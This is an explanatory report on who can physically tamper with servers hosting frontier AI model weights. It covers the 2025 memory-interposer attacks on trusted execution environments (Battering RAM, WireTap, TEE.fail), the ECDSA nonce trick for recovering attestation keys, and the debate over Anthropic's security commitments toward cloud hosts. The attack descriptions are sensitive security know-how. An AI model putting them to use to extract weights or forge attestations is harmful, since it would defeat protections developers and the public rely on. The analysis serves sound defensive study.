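# Who can physically tamper with servers in third-party data centers

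## Hosted AI servers and the attacks that need physical access

A large AI model runs on servers in a data center, a building that supplies thousands of machines with power, cooling and network connections. The developer, the company that trained the model and owns it, often owns neither the building nor the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing capacity from operators, companies that run the data center, the servers in it, or both. The operators' employees and contractors install the servers, replace failed parts and control who enters the room. The developer therefore depends on the operator to keep strangers away from the machines that hold its most valuable property.

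To reduce that dependence, chipmakers sell processors that encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks that defeat this encryption with a cheap circuit fitted between a server's memory and its motherboard. All three require someone to open the server, so their importance for AI developers depends on who can do that.

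### Model weights and why a copy is worth stealing

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The most capable models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a wallet. Anyone with the file and enough AI chips can run the model, and the copy works as well as the original.

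A thief thus gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and benefits from the failed experiments that preceded it. A developer that serves its model over the internet can block requests for help with a cyberattack, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It cannot do any of this with a stolen copy on someone else's machines, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer also cannot take the copy back. The copy loses value as better models come out, so the newest weights are the most valuable to steal.

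Developers can encrypt a model's weights on disk and in transit over a network. But the chips that run the model still need the weights in readable form, and a popular model runs day and night on many servers.

### Who owns, runs and repairs the servers

Five arrangements cover most of the ways a developer can house a model. Contracts vary, so the table shows the usual division of labor.

| Arrangement | Owner of the building | Owner of the servers | Who administers them | Who repairs them |
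|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own building | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff, manufacturers' engineers, contractors |
| Leased hall | Landlord | Usually the developer | Developer | Developer's staff or contractors; the landlord's staff look after power and cooling |
| Large cloud | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company for the machine, developer for its own software | Cloud company's technicians and contractors |
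| Colocation | Colocation company | Each tenant | Each tenant, mostly from a distance | Tenant's staff, or the colocation company's technicians on request |
| Customer's premises | Customer | Customer or the supplier | Customer, supplier or both | Customer's staff or the manufacturer's engineers |

In colocation, several companies rent space for their own servers in one building, with cages or locked cabinets between them. In a leased hall, one tenant rents a whole room or building. In both cases, the landlord's guards and electricians work near machines they have no right to open.

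A cloud company usually runs a hypervisor, the software that splits a physical server into virtual machines for customers, and the developer administers only what runs inside its own virtual machines. Some customers instead rent the whole physical server and run the operating system themselves. In both cases, the cloud company's technicians can pull the server out of the rack.

Hosting arrangements can also involve several layers of companies. At the Abilene campus in Texas, which OpenAI uses, Crusoe constructed the buildings and Oracle runs the servers. An AI developer there has one contract with the cloud company and may have none with the firm that employs the guards or the people who maintain the cooling.

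Models that run on customers' premises are still a small part of the market. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs its Gemini models on hardware inside the customer's building. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons. In such cases the developer gives up physical control altogether, although a weapons laboratory probably guards its machines better than most data center landlords do.

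### Where the main developers keep their models

Developers sign new hosting contracts every few months, but at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the widest range of hosts. It had relied on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as it grew, and in October 2025 it committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services. In November it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services. It also rented capacity from Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips.

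Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon, which had built a large cluster for it in Indiana under the name Project Rainier. In October 2025 it made a deal with Google to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and in November it committed $30 billion to Azure. That month it also announced that Fluidstack, another cloud company, would build $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York to Anthropic's requirements.

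Google, Meta and xAI kept most of their own frontier work on sites that they ran themselves. Meta rented from CoreWeave as well.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all train their own large models, so both OpenAI and Anthropic run on machines that belong to competitors. Microsoft also held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google had each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A host that has invested in its customer would damage both that investment and its cloud business if customers caught it stealing. Oracle and CoreWeave sell capacity and do not compete at the frontier of model training, which removes one motive for theft but is little evidence of how well they supervise their technicians.

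### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Encryption protects data on a disk or a cable. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it doesn't protect data in use, because a server needs the data unencrypted to process it. Chipmakers address this with trusted execution environments (TEEs). The processor keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of the part of main memory that a TEE uses. Many designs also encrypt that part with a circuit inside the processor. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists the current products for servers: Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, which each protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia offers a comparable feature, Confidential Computing, on its AI chips.

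Schneier says the design is meant to have one company run the chip, another secure it, and a third control the data. A developer that trusts Intel would no longer have to trust the cloud company that bought the processor from Intel.

A remote developer needs evidence that the server really has such a processor with the protection switched on, which attestation provides. The hardware produces a report on what it is and what software it has loaded, then signs the report with an attestation key, a secret that only a genuine chip should hold and that the manufacturer has already certified. The remote party traces the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the report with what it expected before sending anything confidential. A developer could use this check to decide whether to send a server the key that decrypts the weights.

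The whole scheme depends on attestation keys staying secret. Someone who extracts a key from a single processor can sign reports that describe any machine as safe, including one with no protection.

### How an interposer defeats memory encryption

A server's main memory sits on removable modules called DIMMs, which plug into slots on the motherboard. A memory interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record or alter the traffic. That traffic is encrypted, but current server TEEs encrypt it deterministically, so a recording is still useful to an attacker.

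The processor computes each block of ciphertext C from the secret key K, the physical address a and the plaintext P, so C = E(K, a, P). If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires twice. An observer who can make the protected program handle known values can compile a dictionary that pairs ciphertexts with plaintexts, then use it to look up ciphertexts whose plaintexts are unknown.

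Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness because its encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write. The server version had to protect far more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the increase as from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, and describes deterministic encryption as the tradeoff for it.

Lee, Jung and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). They watched the memory traffic of an Intel SGX processor and recovered confidential data from two applications, a spelling checker and a database cache. Chuang and colleagues report that Lee and Jung's team put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Until the 2025 attacks lowered the cost, defenders of TEEs could reasonably reply that hardly anyone would go to the trouble.

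| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | No published figure | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Three minutes in press reports; no figure in the researchers' poster | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a virtual machine under AMD's protection |

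DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and DDR5 is the one in current servers.

**Battering RAM** came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer actively interferes with the signals so that two addresses lead to the same physical location in memory. An attacker can then reach protected contents through an address that the processor does not guard. The same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, did something similar, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. According to KU Leuven, the new attack gets past those fixes, works on both companies' servers and leaves no trace.

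**WireTap**, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes data and does not alter it. The team built the interposer from second-hand electronics, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives its cost. Extracting the attestation key took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

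**TEE.fail**, by largely the same researchers, extended WireTap to DDR5. Its main target was the Intel software whose signatures back every SGX and TDX attestation on a machine. For each signature, this software uses a random one-time number k, which it processes a few digits at a time. At each step, the digits determine which entry it fetches from a table in memory. Chuang and colleagues recovered k from a single signing operation by matching the ciphertexts of those fetches to the ciphertexts of the table. In this signature scheme (ECDSA), anyone who knows k can compute the long-term private key d from one signature, since d = (s·k − z)/r in the scheme's modular arithmetic, where r and s are the signature and z is a digest of the signed message. Intel rated the machine the researchers attacked as fully up to date and trusted, its best status.

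AMD's processors were compromised more narrowly than Intel's. Sakurai notes that Intel's SGX and TDX keep the attestation key in main memory, so an interposer can reach it and an attacker can forge an Intel attestation. Chuang and colleagues instead took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertexts from a malicious hypervisor, but it does not hide them from an interposer.

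### What the costs and times leave out

The prices cover only the equipment, not the expertise of the people who used it or the months of work that a first success took. Later attackers can skip some of that because the research is public. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could build the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

TEE.fail requires administrator control of the server's software as well as physical access. Its interposer can monitor only one memory channel, on a machine that needs at least eight DIMMs to run SGX or TDX. TEE.fail therefore also modifies the operating system kernel to place the targeted data on the monitored module and to control the pace of the protected program. A technician who can open the server but has no administrator access could not repeat the attack without help. A cloud company that runs both the building and the hypervisor already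 has both kinds of access.

The three-minute figure comes from Dan Goodin, security editor of Ars Technica. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack" but does not say when the three minutes begin. Schneier repeats the phrase. Three minutes seems too short for taking a server out of service, opening it, fitting the device and gaining control of the operating system, so the figure probably covers only the last step. Goodin also reports that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and that the attacker does not have to reconnect it after the attack.

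An attacker may not need to enter the target's data center. With a key from a server in their own basement, they can convince a distant user that an unprotected machine is secure. Chuang and colleagues did this with applications built on dstack, a toolkit for confidential computing. One of the applications was a front end for a language model. The workloads ran with no protection, yet the users' software still received a valid Nvidia attestation, which came from a different computer. They also demonstrated attacks on cryptocurrency services such as BuilderNet and Secret Network, where strangers may be able to join with their own hardware. An AI developer that knows which company houses its servers is much less exposed to this attack, as long as it checks more than the attestation's signature. Neither of the two research groups extracted a frontier model's weights. During use, the weights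 sit mainly in high-bandwidth memory inside the AI chip's package, which a device in a DIMM slot can't reach.

### What the chipmakers promise to stop

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but say that such attacks lie outside what their products protect against. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against alteration or replay. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It says an integrity mode on its more recent server processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. When the TEE.fail attack appeared, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the affected platforms but left the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments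 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced that the company planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

The exclusion is old, and Intel stated it in a 2021 publication, but customers could understandably have missed it. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed its TEE protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic had written in a post that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". He counted more than a dozen other organizations that gave confusing or false assurances. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told him that the exclusion surprised him because physical access is "the entire point". That is a fair criticism of the marketing but less fair to the products, which still stop an intruder who has taken over a server's software remotely. Such intrusions are surely more common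 than physical attacks.

A fix will not come soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine of existing processors through a microcode update (a patch to the chip's internal instructions), and Intel's spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would bring significant costs. In September 2026, Sakurai wrote that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

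When the TEE.fail researchers published their attack, they knew of no use of it outside the laboratory, and their 2026 poster reports none. For ethical reasons, they had attacked copies of the cryptocurrency services rather than the services themselves. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a victim would have little to report if KU Leuven is right that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

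### The people who could reach a server

Because the encryption cannot exclude whoever holds the machine, it matters who that is. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking confidential software inside a TEE, recommends that no party with an incentive to cheat have physical access to the host machine, and suggests cloud companies as natural candidates for a neutral host. This suggestion assumes that the cloud company has no stake in the matter, which is debatable when Amazon hosts OpenAI or Microsoft hosts Anthropic.

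Researchers at KU Leuven name two routes to a motherboard, maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance. Technicians have a routine reason to open servers because they replace failed parts. Contractors often do the same work, or service the power and cooling nearby, under another company's supervision. The operator's managers seldom touch a machine, but they can order others to and can arrange the administrator access that technicians lack. Suppliers and shippers also handle servers and memory modules before the operator receives them. In a colocation building, neighboring tenants have a legitimate reason to be inside, and some are a few meters from the developer's cage.

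States can work through any of these people, by bribing or recruiting an employee or by altering a shipment. A state with authority over the operator can also order it to admit government agents. At a foreign site, that state may not be the developer's own.

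## The case for relying on guarded data centers

Intel and AMD leave protection against physical attacks to whoever runs the data center. Many engineers who design systems around TEEs accept this, as long as the data center belongs to a large cloud company. Sakurai argues that the more strictly a company guards a machine, the harder it is to install an interposer. On this view, customers can keep using the processors despite the 2025 attacks if they choose a well-guarded data center.

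Blockchain companies reacted to the attacks in much this way. Some of their networks had let anyone with a valid attestation join. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, covers the responses that the networks' developers published. Every network it covers either already restricted who could run a server or began to. AI developers already use professional operators, so for them the case depends on how well those operators guard the machines and what would stop the operators from misusing the machines themselves.

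### Guards, doors and alarms

*One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes six layers of physical security at Google's data centers, with a badge reader at every access point. Employees can enter only the layers their jobs require, so someone cleared for the second layer cannot enter the third. At some layers, a person must swipe a badge and then step into a circle lock, a tubular doorway that admits one person at a time. The lock checks the badge again and scans the person's eyes. A door that stays open too long alerts security staff. Trucks need approval to reach the loading dock, which is isolated from the rest of the building, and a guard attends every shipment. In the sixth layer, staff erase used disks.

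In an overview last updated in June 2024, Google also lists metal detectors, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. It keeps some servers in other companies' data centers, where it adds its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors to the operator's security. Google evidently doesn't consider an ordinary operator's security enough for its own servers.

These measures keep strangers out, but they don't stop a technician who is allowed inside. *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center*, last updated in May 2024, describes Google's defenses against that threat. Google removes or disables ports on its servers, encrypts the disks and installs sensors that report tampering. "In certain scenarios" it also puts locked enclosures around the racks. If a rack door alarm coincides with a signal that someone has opened a server, Google's software can wipe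 sensitive data, disconnect the rack from the network and move the work to other machines. Google concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data".

That conclusion is stronger than the description supports. Google doesn't give the share of racks that have enclosures, and a technician also has to open the server to replace a memory module. Wiping protects the data that was on the machine when the alarm went off, but not data loaded later if someone has left a device inside, so staff would also need to inspect the server before returning it to service. Google wrote the document more than a year before the 2025 attacks and doesn't discuss interposers in it.

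Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives less detail. Its *Nitro System security in context* says the company strictly controls access at the perimeter and the building entrance. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Amazon's and Microsoft's facilities as comparable to Google's. That is plausible for companies of their size, but it is one engineer's judgment.

### How many people the attack needs

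The same author calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to obtain the equipment, get it past armed guards and biometric checks, install it on a live system and retrieve the data. Several people would know about it, and any of them might leave traces or report the others. But the survey puts TEE.fail at 15 minutes, longer than the press figure though still short, and treats the building's security as the only remaining obstacle to obtaining the attestation keys.

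The argument is stronger for TEE.fail, which also needs administrator control. In a small hosting company, one person may hold both the key to the cage and the administrator password. A large cloud company can give the key and the password to different people, so a thief would have to recruit at least two people, perhaps in different cities.

Some attacks would attract less notice than carrying a device into the building. The author thinks that a single privileged insider could perhaps tamper with the firmware that starts customers' virtual machines, and that a state could get what it wants through the cloud company's lawyers without anyone visiting the site. This supports the case for guarded data centers in one respect, because an attacker with an easier route has little reason to bring in a device. But the developer loses the weights whichever route the attacker uses.

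### AWS Nitro and the NCC Group review

AWS has tried to give its administrators no access they could misuse. Its Nitro System underlies every virtual server that customers have started on its main computing service since early 2018. Purpose-built cards control the machine and its connections independently of the main processor, a security chip protects the firmware from unauthorized changes, and a deliberately minimal hypervisor isolates customers' virtual servers from one another. AWS staff cannot log in to the underlying machine and can only send it requests from a fixed list through an administrative API. AWS calls this a "no-operator access design".

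In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design of its Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven AWS claims in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC's report, and found that the design fully supported all of them. These included claims that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative request can reach customer content, that AWS logs every administrative request, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. AWS announced that NCC had "affirmed our claims".

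The review did not cover attackers with physical access to the hardware. Redford and Kuan list the physical environment, the physical security controls and the Nitro cards as out of scope, and where physical attackers came up, they either excluded them or left them to another study. They worked mostly from interviews with Nitro engineers and from AWS's documents, ran no practical tests, and say they cannot confirm that AWS built what it designed. They also give no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS chooses to make them or is forced to.

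AWS limits the damage any one employee can do, but this protects model weights less than most data. An employee's access token expires quickly and works only for specified resources, and quotas cap how many machines one employee can affect. Redford and Kuan therefore compare the harm from a malicious insider to that of a small hardware failure. That is reassuring for a company that wants its website to stay up, but a thief of model weights needs only one complete copy, which may sit on a single server or a handful of them.

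The review is still useful evidence that, if AWS built the system as designed, no colleague could give a technician administrator control of a Nitro host. But the technician may not need that control. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Nitro lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's TEEs and does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. AWS relies on its guards for that protection, but it also sells Nitro-based servers that stand in customers' own buildings, without those guards.

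### Trusting a company in one role and not in the other

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, the customer need not trust the hypervisor, the cloud employees who administer it, or technicians who handle machines that are switched off. The customer must trust AMD, and must trust whoever houses the running machine not to attack it physically. In today's clouds, the same company usually houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, so the customer trusts that company not to attack the hardware even while distrusting it as administrator of the software.

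A customer who distrusts a cloud company's hypervisor can still sensibly believe that the company protects its buildings better than its software. Asad and colleagues explain that treating the hypervisor as hostile is a worst-case assumption and doesn't imply that any cloud company has bad intentions. An intruder may be able to take over a hypervisor from another continent, but only someone in the building can fit an interposer.

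Asad and colleagues argue that TEE.fail and Battering RAM confirm that TEEs should not have to withstand physical attacks. This is a fair reading of AMD's specification, but it makes customers more dependent on whoever keeps the hardware. AMD has shifted its own position slightly, as its current firmware checks for the manipulation used in BadRAM at startup and its attestation records that the check took place.

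The split also depends on the two halves of the company acting independently. If its directors decided to take a customer's model, they could give orders both to the people who run the hypervisor and to the people who open the servers.

### Why a cloud company would not steal

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a distant user to check that a protected virtual machine runs in a particular cloud company's data center. The check is useful only if the data center is safe, so the paper treats the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". It argues that a cloud company that tampered with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

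Their attacker controls the hypervisor and may work with insiders who have administrator access. But they rule out physical tampering and assume that nobody altered the machine before it reached the data center. Sakurai, who proposes a competing design, makes similar assumptions and leaves physical security and purchasing to the organization that manages the machines.

"Disinterested" describes a cloud company well in some of the examples that Rezabek and colleagues give, such as a genomics firm or an online bank whose customers want to know where their data goes. But a cloud company that has little use for a stranger's genome may have a great deal of use for a rival's frontier model. The argument can still hold in that case, because it requires only that the company's expected loss from tampering exceed its gain, which can be tested with rough numbers. A larger gain does, however, require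 a larger penalty or a better chance of detection.

The reputation argument also works better for companies than for individual workers. A technician who takes a bribe does not bear the cloud company's lost revenue. The technician is deterred by the prospect of prison and the chance of being seen by a colleague or recorded by a camera, so the argument still depends on how well the data center is guarded.

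Dionna Glaze makes a more modest case for the technology. Before leaving Google for Apple in 2025, she pushed for more openness about the firmware behind Google's confidential virtual machines. In remarks quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, she rejects the goal of not having to trust the host, because no layer of security has ever been impenetrable. She thinks confidential computing is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Without a TEE, a cloud company that receives a government order can have an administrator copy a virtual machine's memory. If the virtual machine is protected by a TEE, the company would have to subvert its own firmware or attack its own hardware, and it could at least argue that this is too much to ask.

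Glaze doubts that a cloud company would ever order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business. This reputation argument is weaker against a government order. Customers may forgive a company that had no choice, and the company is not weighing a gain against the loss of business. The protection then comes from the expense of tampering, which the 2025 attacks reduced. The main remaining obstacles are the skilled labor required, the disruption and the number of people who would have to keep quiet. The survey adds that Glaze's argument assumes one legal and business setting and may not apply to a server in another country.

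### What has to be true

A developer can rely on this view only if every building that holds its weights has the kind of protection Google describes. Google was writing about sites where it runs the security. A specialist cloud company or a colocation landlord may protect its sites as well, but the developer would have to check every one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that each additional operator who holds a secret is another single point of failure. OpenAI uses several hosts, and a thief would need to succeed at only one of them.

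Inside each building, the operator has to prevent anyone from working on an open server alone and unobserved. Its staff must inspect machines on arrival and after repairs, because the designs described here all depend on hardware that is unaltered at the start. The people who might notice a theft must also be free to tell the developer. If they stay silent, or the law forbids them to speak, the operator's reputation doesn't suffer, and the operator has much less reason to behave honestly.

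The case also holds only if the operator has more to lose than to gain from tampering, and no government with power over the operator wants the weights badly enough to order it to open a server. Better guards cannot ensure either condition, because they take orders from the operator.

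## The case for treating the operator as a possible attacker

Guards offer little protection if the operator is the attacker. The researchers who developed the 2025 attacks include operators among the possible attackers, and a cloud company already has the administrator control and physical access that TEE.fail requires.

Schneier accepts that the attacks require physical access, but replies that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" (a secure enclave is another name for a TEE). If customers shouldn't have to trust the company that runs the chip, a TEE has to keep that company out, even though the company can open the server at any time.

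Rob Stubbs, a reader who commented under Schneier's post, thinks this is too much to expect of a processor. He says TEEs mainly protect data from malicious code on the same system. Protecting a whole server from physical attack would require anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, specialized devices that store cryptographic keys. Stubbs is probably right about the engineering, and the chipmakers say much the same. But many customers bought a TEE to avoid trusting the operator, and they would have to trust the operator again if they accepted his answer.

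### Habryka's argument about Claude

Schneier was writing about cloud computing in general. The fullest public argument about frontier model weights is Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people argue about AI risk, and published the post there in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its Claude models.

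Habryka argues that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, and that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take the weights from its own company's data centers. If so, Anthropic was breaking its own policy. He thinks Anthropic should keep to its policy, but he doesn't call the hosting arrangements reckless and isn't even sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

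Two Anthropic employees replied: Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky. Some of the replies argue that a cloud company is unlikely to steal from its customer. Habryka agrees, so those replies don't address his main point, which is about what Anthropic had promised.

### Where Claude runs

Habryka starts from the premise that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the data centers that hold them. This is hard to dispute as long as the operator's machines need the weights in readable form.

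Habryka infers the number of sites from where cloud companies offer Claude. Amazon and Google offered it in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft was about to start offering it too. This public evidence strongly suggests a large number of data centers, although a count of regions may overstate the total because Amazon can serve customers in one region from machines in another. Habryka also infers that these are ordinary data centers, without the precautions that cloud companies take in the separate facilities they run for governments. He is probably right, but Anthropic has not published the terms under which these companies hold its model weights.

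Clinton replied that Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss specific partnerships. ASL-3 protections guard against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put them in place for the release of Claude Opus 4. The policy in force at the time partly supports Clinton's claim, since it required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment.

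But even a protection that is in place everywhere may do little against the host. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists the ASL-3 controls the company planned in October 2024. Most concern its own staff, software and premises, such as requiring more than one person to authorize access to the weights and having specialists sweep physical spaces for surveillance devices. For the cloud, Anthropic planned regular audits and standards to prevent misconfiguration. These would help keep a hacker out of its cloud accounts, but they wouldn't stop a cloud company's technician from opening a server. Anthropic called the list a high-level overview and withheld sensitive details, so it may have had other controls that would.

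In a postscript, Habryka says Microsoft's data centers are "generally known" to be much less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guesses that many less capable attackers could now reach Claude's weights. He says he is "really not confident" of this and gives no evidence. The engineer at Ritual rated Microsoft's facilities as comparable to Google's.

### What a senior executive could arrange

Habryka thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have access to cameras at its hosts' data centers, or to tamper-proof records of who has approached the machines. Even with both, Anthropic would depend on the operator to tell it where the machines were and what the cameras covered. He argues that an espionage team at the cloud company, with a senior executive's support, would have "virtually unlimited physical access" to servers running Claude in at least one data center.

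This premise is a judgment about how large companies work. An executive could plausibly get a team into the building with the operator's permission. "Virtually unlimited" seems too strong, because the team would need help from people who run the site, and any of them might refuse or report it. The operator could reduce that risk by presenting the work as a repair or an inspection, but nobody outside these companies knows how many people would need to know the truth.

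Karnofsky doubted that these companies had executive-backed teams whose job was to steal from partners. He also doubted that executives would agree to such a theft until AI was far more capable than it was in late 2025. But Habryka's argument doesn't require a standing team, because a cloud company could assemble one from the engineers who already design and repair its servers.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak disputed the motive in a Twitter exchange that Habryka reproduced, saying that Microsoft would risk far more market value than it could gain and that the executives would go to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain, and he put the chance of an attempt within a year at a few percent.

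He also described circumstances, not far from today's, in which stealing model weights might be profitable. Suppose that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best frontier model, and that stolen weights raise the chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10). If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the theft is profitable unless getting caught would cost more than 30 percent of that value (0.03 ÷ 0.10). This calculation leaves out the executives' fear of prison, which the share price doesn't reflect, and no one has data on the chance of getting caught.

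### Being near a machine and reading its data

Another commenter on the post replied to Habryka's claim that data center executives could more or less walk up to the servers. The commenter accepted that the operator's people could reach the machines but denied that this would give them the weights, saying that Habryka had confused physical proximity with access to the system. The commenter cited Amazon's Nitro and the NCC Group review as proof that no employee can read a customer's data.

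That is correct about someone who only stands beside a rack or tries to log in. But NCC's review did not cover physical attacks, so it can't show what would happen if Amazon's own engineers took a server apart.

Habryka conceded that nobody could "just walk up", but said that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of success, and that a "mildly sophisticated" team could read the weights from the median rack that runs Claude. He pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on confidential inference (running a model so that the host can't see the weights), and took the paper's recommendations as a sign that current data centers fall short. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since Anthropic may have persuaded its own hosts to do more than usual.

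Habryka's view of how easy the extraction would be is a judgment based on what he describes as decent familiarity with computer security and a few dozen hours of thought on this question. He doesn't work through an attack on the servers that run Claude. The 2025 attacks don't show how easy it would be either, because none of them took a frontier model from an AI chip. But a cloud company would have advantages that university researchers lacked: the servers' designs, spare machines to practice on and, in the case of Amazon and Google, chips that it designed itself.

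### What Anthropic had promised

The premise about Anthropic's promise has the best public evidence, because anyone can read the policy. In version 2.2, effective from May 14, 2025, Anthropic set itself the standard of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It then listed the attackers it had in mind:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups and terrorist organizations
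- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees
- state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques

The entry for corporate espionage teams has no exception for companies that host the weights. But Anthropic excluded some attackers from the standard, and two of those exclusions might cover a cloud company.

One exclusion covers roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using zero-days, which are flaws a product's maker doesn't yet know about. Habryka rejects this exclusion because the theft wouldn't require a zero-day, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would soon grow beyond ten. He may have dismissed it too quickly, since Anthropic defined these groups by their capabilities, whatever method they use in a given theft, and Google has for years employed a team called Project Zero to find zero-days. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky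 relied on this exclusion in the discussion.

They relied on the one for insiders. In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and state-compromised insiders. Before May 14, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

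Karnofsky told Habryka that this change made the scenario out of scope. Habryka also asked Clinton whether Anthropic was confident that none of its hosts could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton eventually gave the same answer as Karnofsky, saying that the May update addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record. This differs from Clinton's first defense. Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere without promising that they will stop the host's executives, but the second defense works only if those executives count as insiders.

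### Who counts as an insider

Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, as did the 5 to 15 people he consulted. He also quoted Claude and Gemini in support, which adds little evidence.

The policy's wording mostly favors him. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". In the changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". The policy also covered vendor and supplier security separately from the insider risk program, which it put under the heading "Workforce".

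Karnofsky found support for a broader meaning on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He also thought the broader group was a natural one, because people with authorized access are all hard to defend against for similar reasons, and a company has its own motives for keeping that group small and vetting its members. Another commenter searched RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which the policy names as guidance. One passage gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests there are other kinds, but almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

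The two readings cover very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered about 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and those he had asked expected 50 to 100. He didn't explain how he reached either figure. Karnofsky replied that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition, and that he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights.

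Habryka and Karnofsky turned out to be counting different people. Habryka meant everyone with access to the *systems*, the footnote's term, which includes a technician who can open the server. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorized access to the *weights*. He said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

| Who is a sophisticated insider | People at the host whom Anthropic excludes | What Anthropic still promises |
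|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights | Technicians, administrators and probably senior executives | Little against the host's own people |
| Only people with authorized access to the weights | Those few whom Anthropic has authorized | Strong protection against everyone else at the host, including those who can reach the machines |

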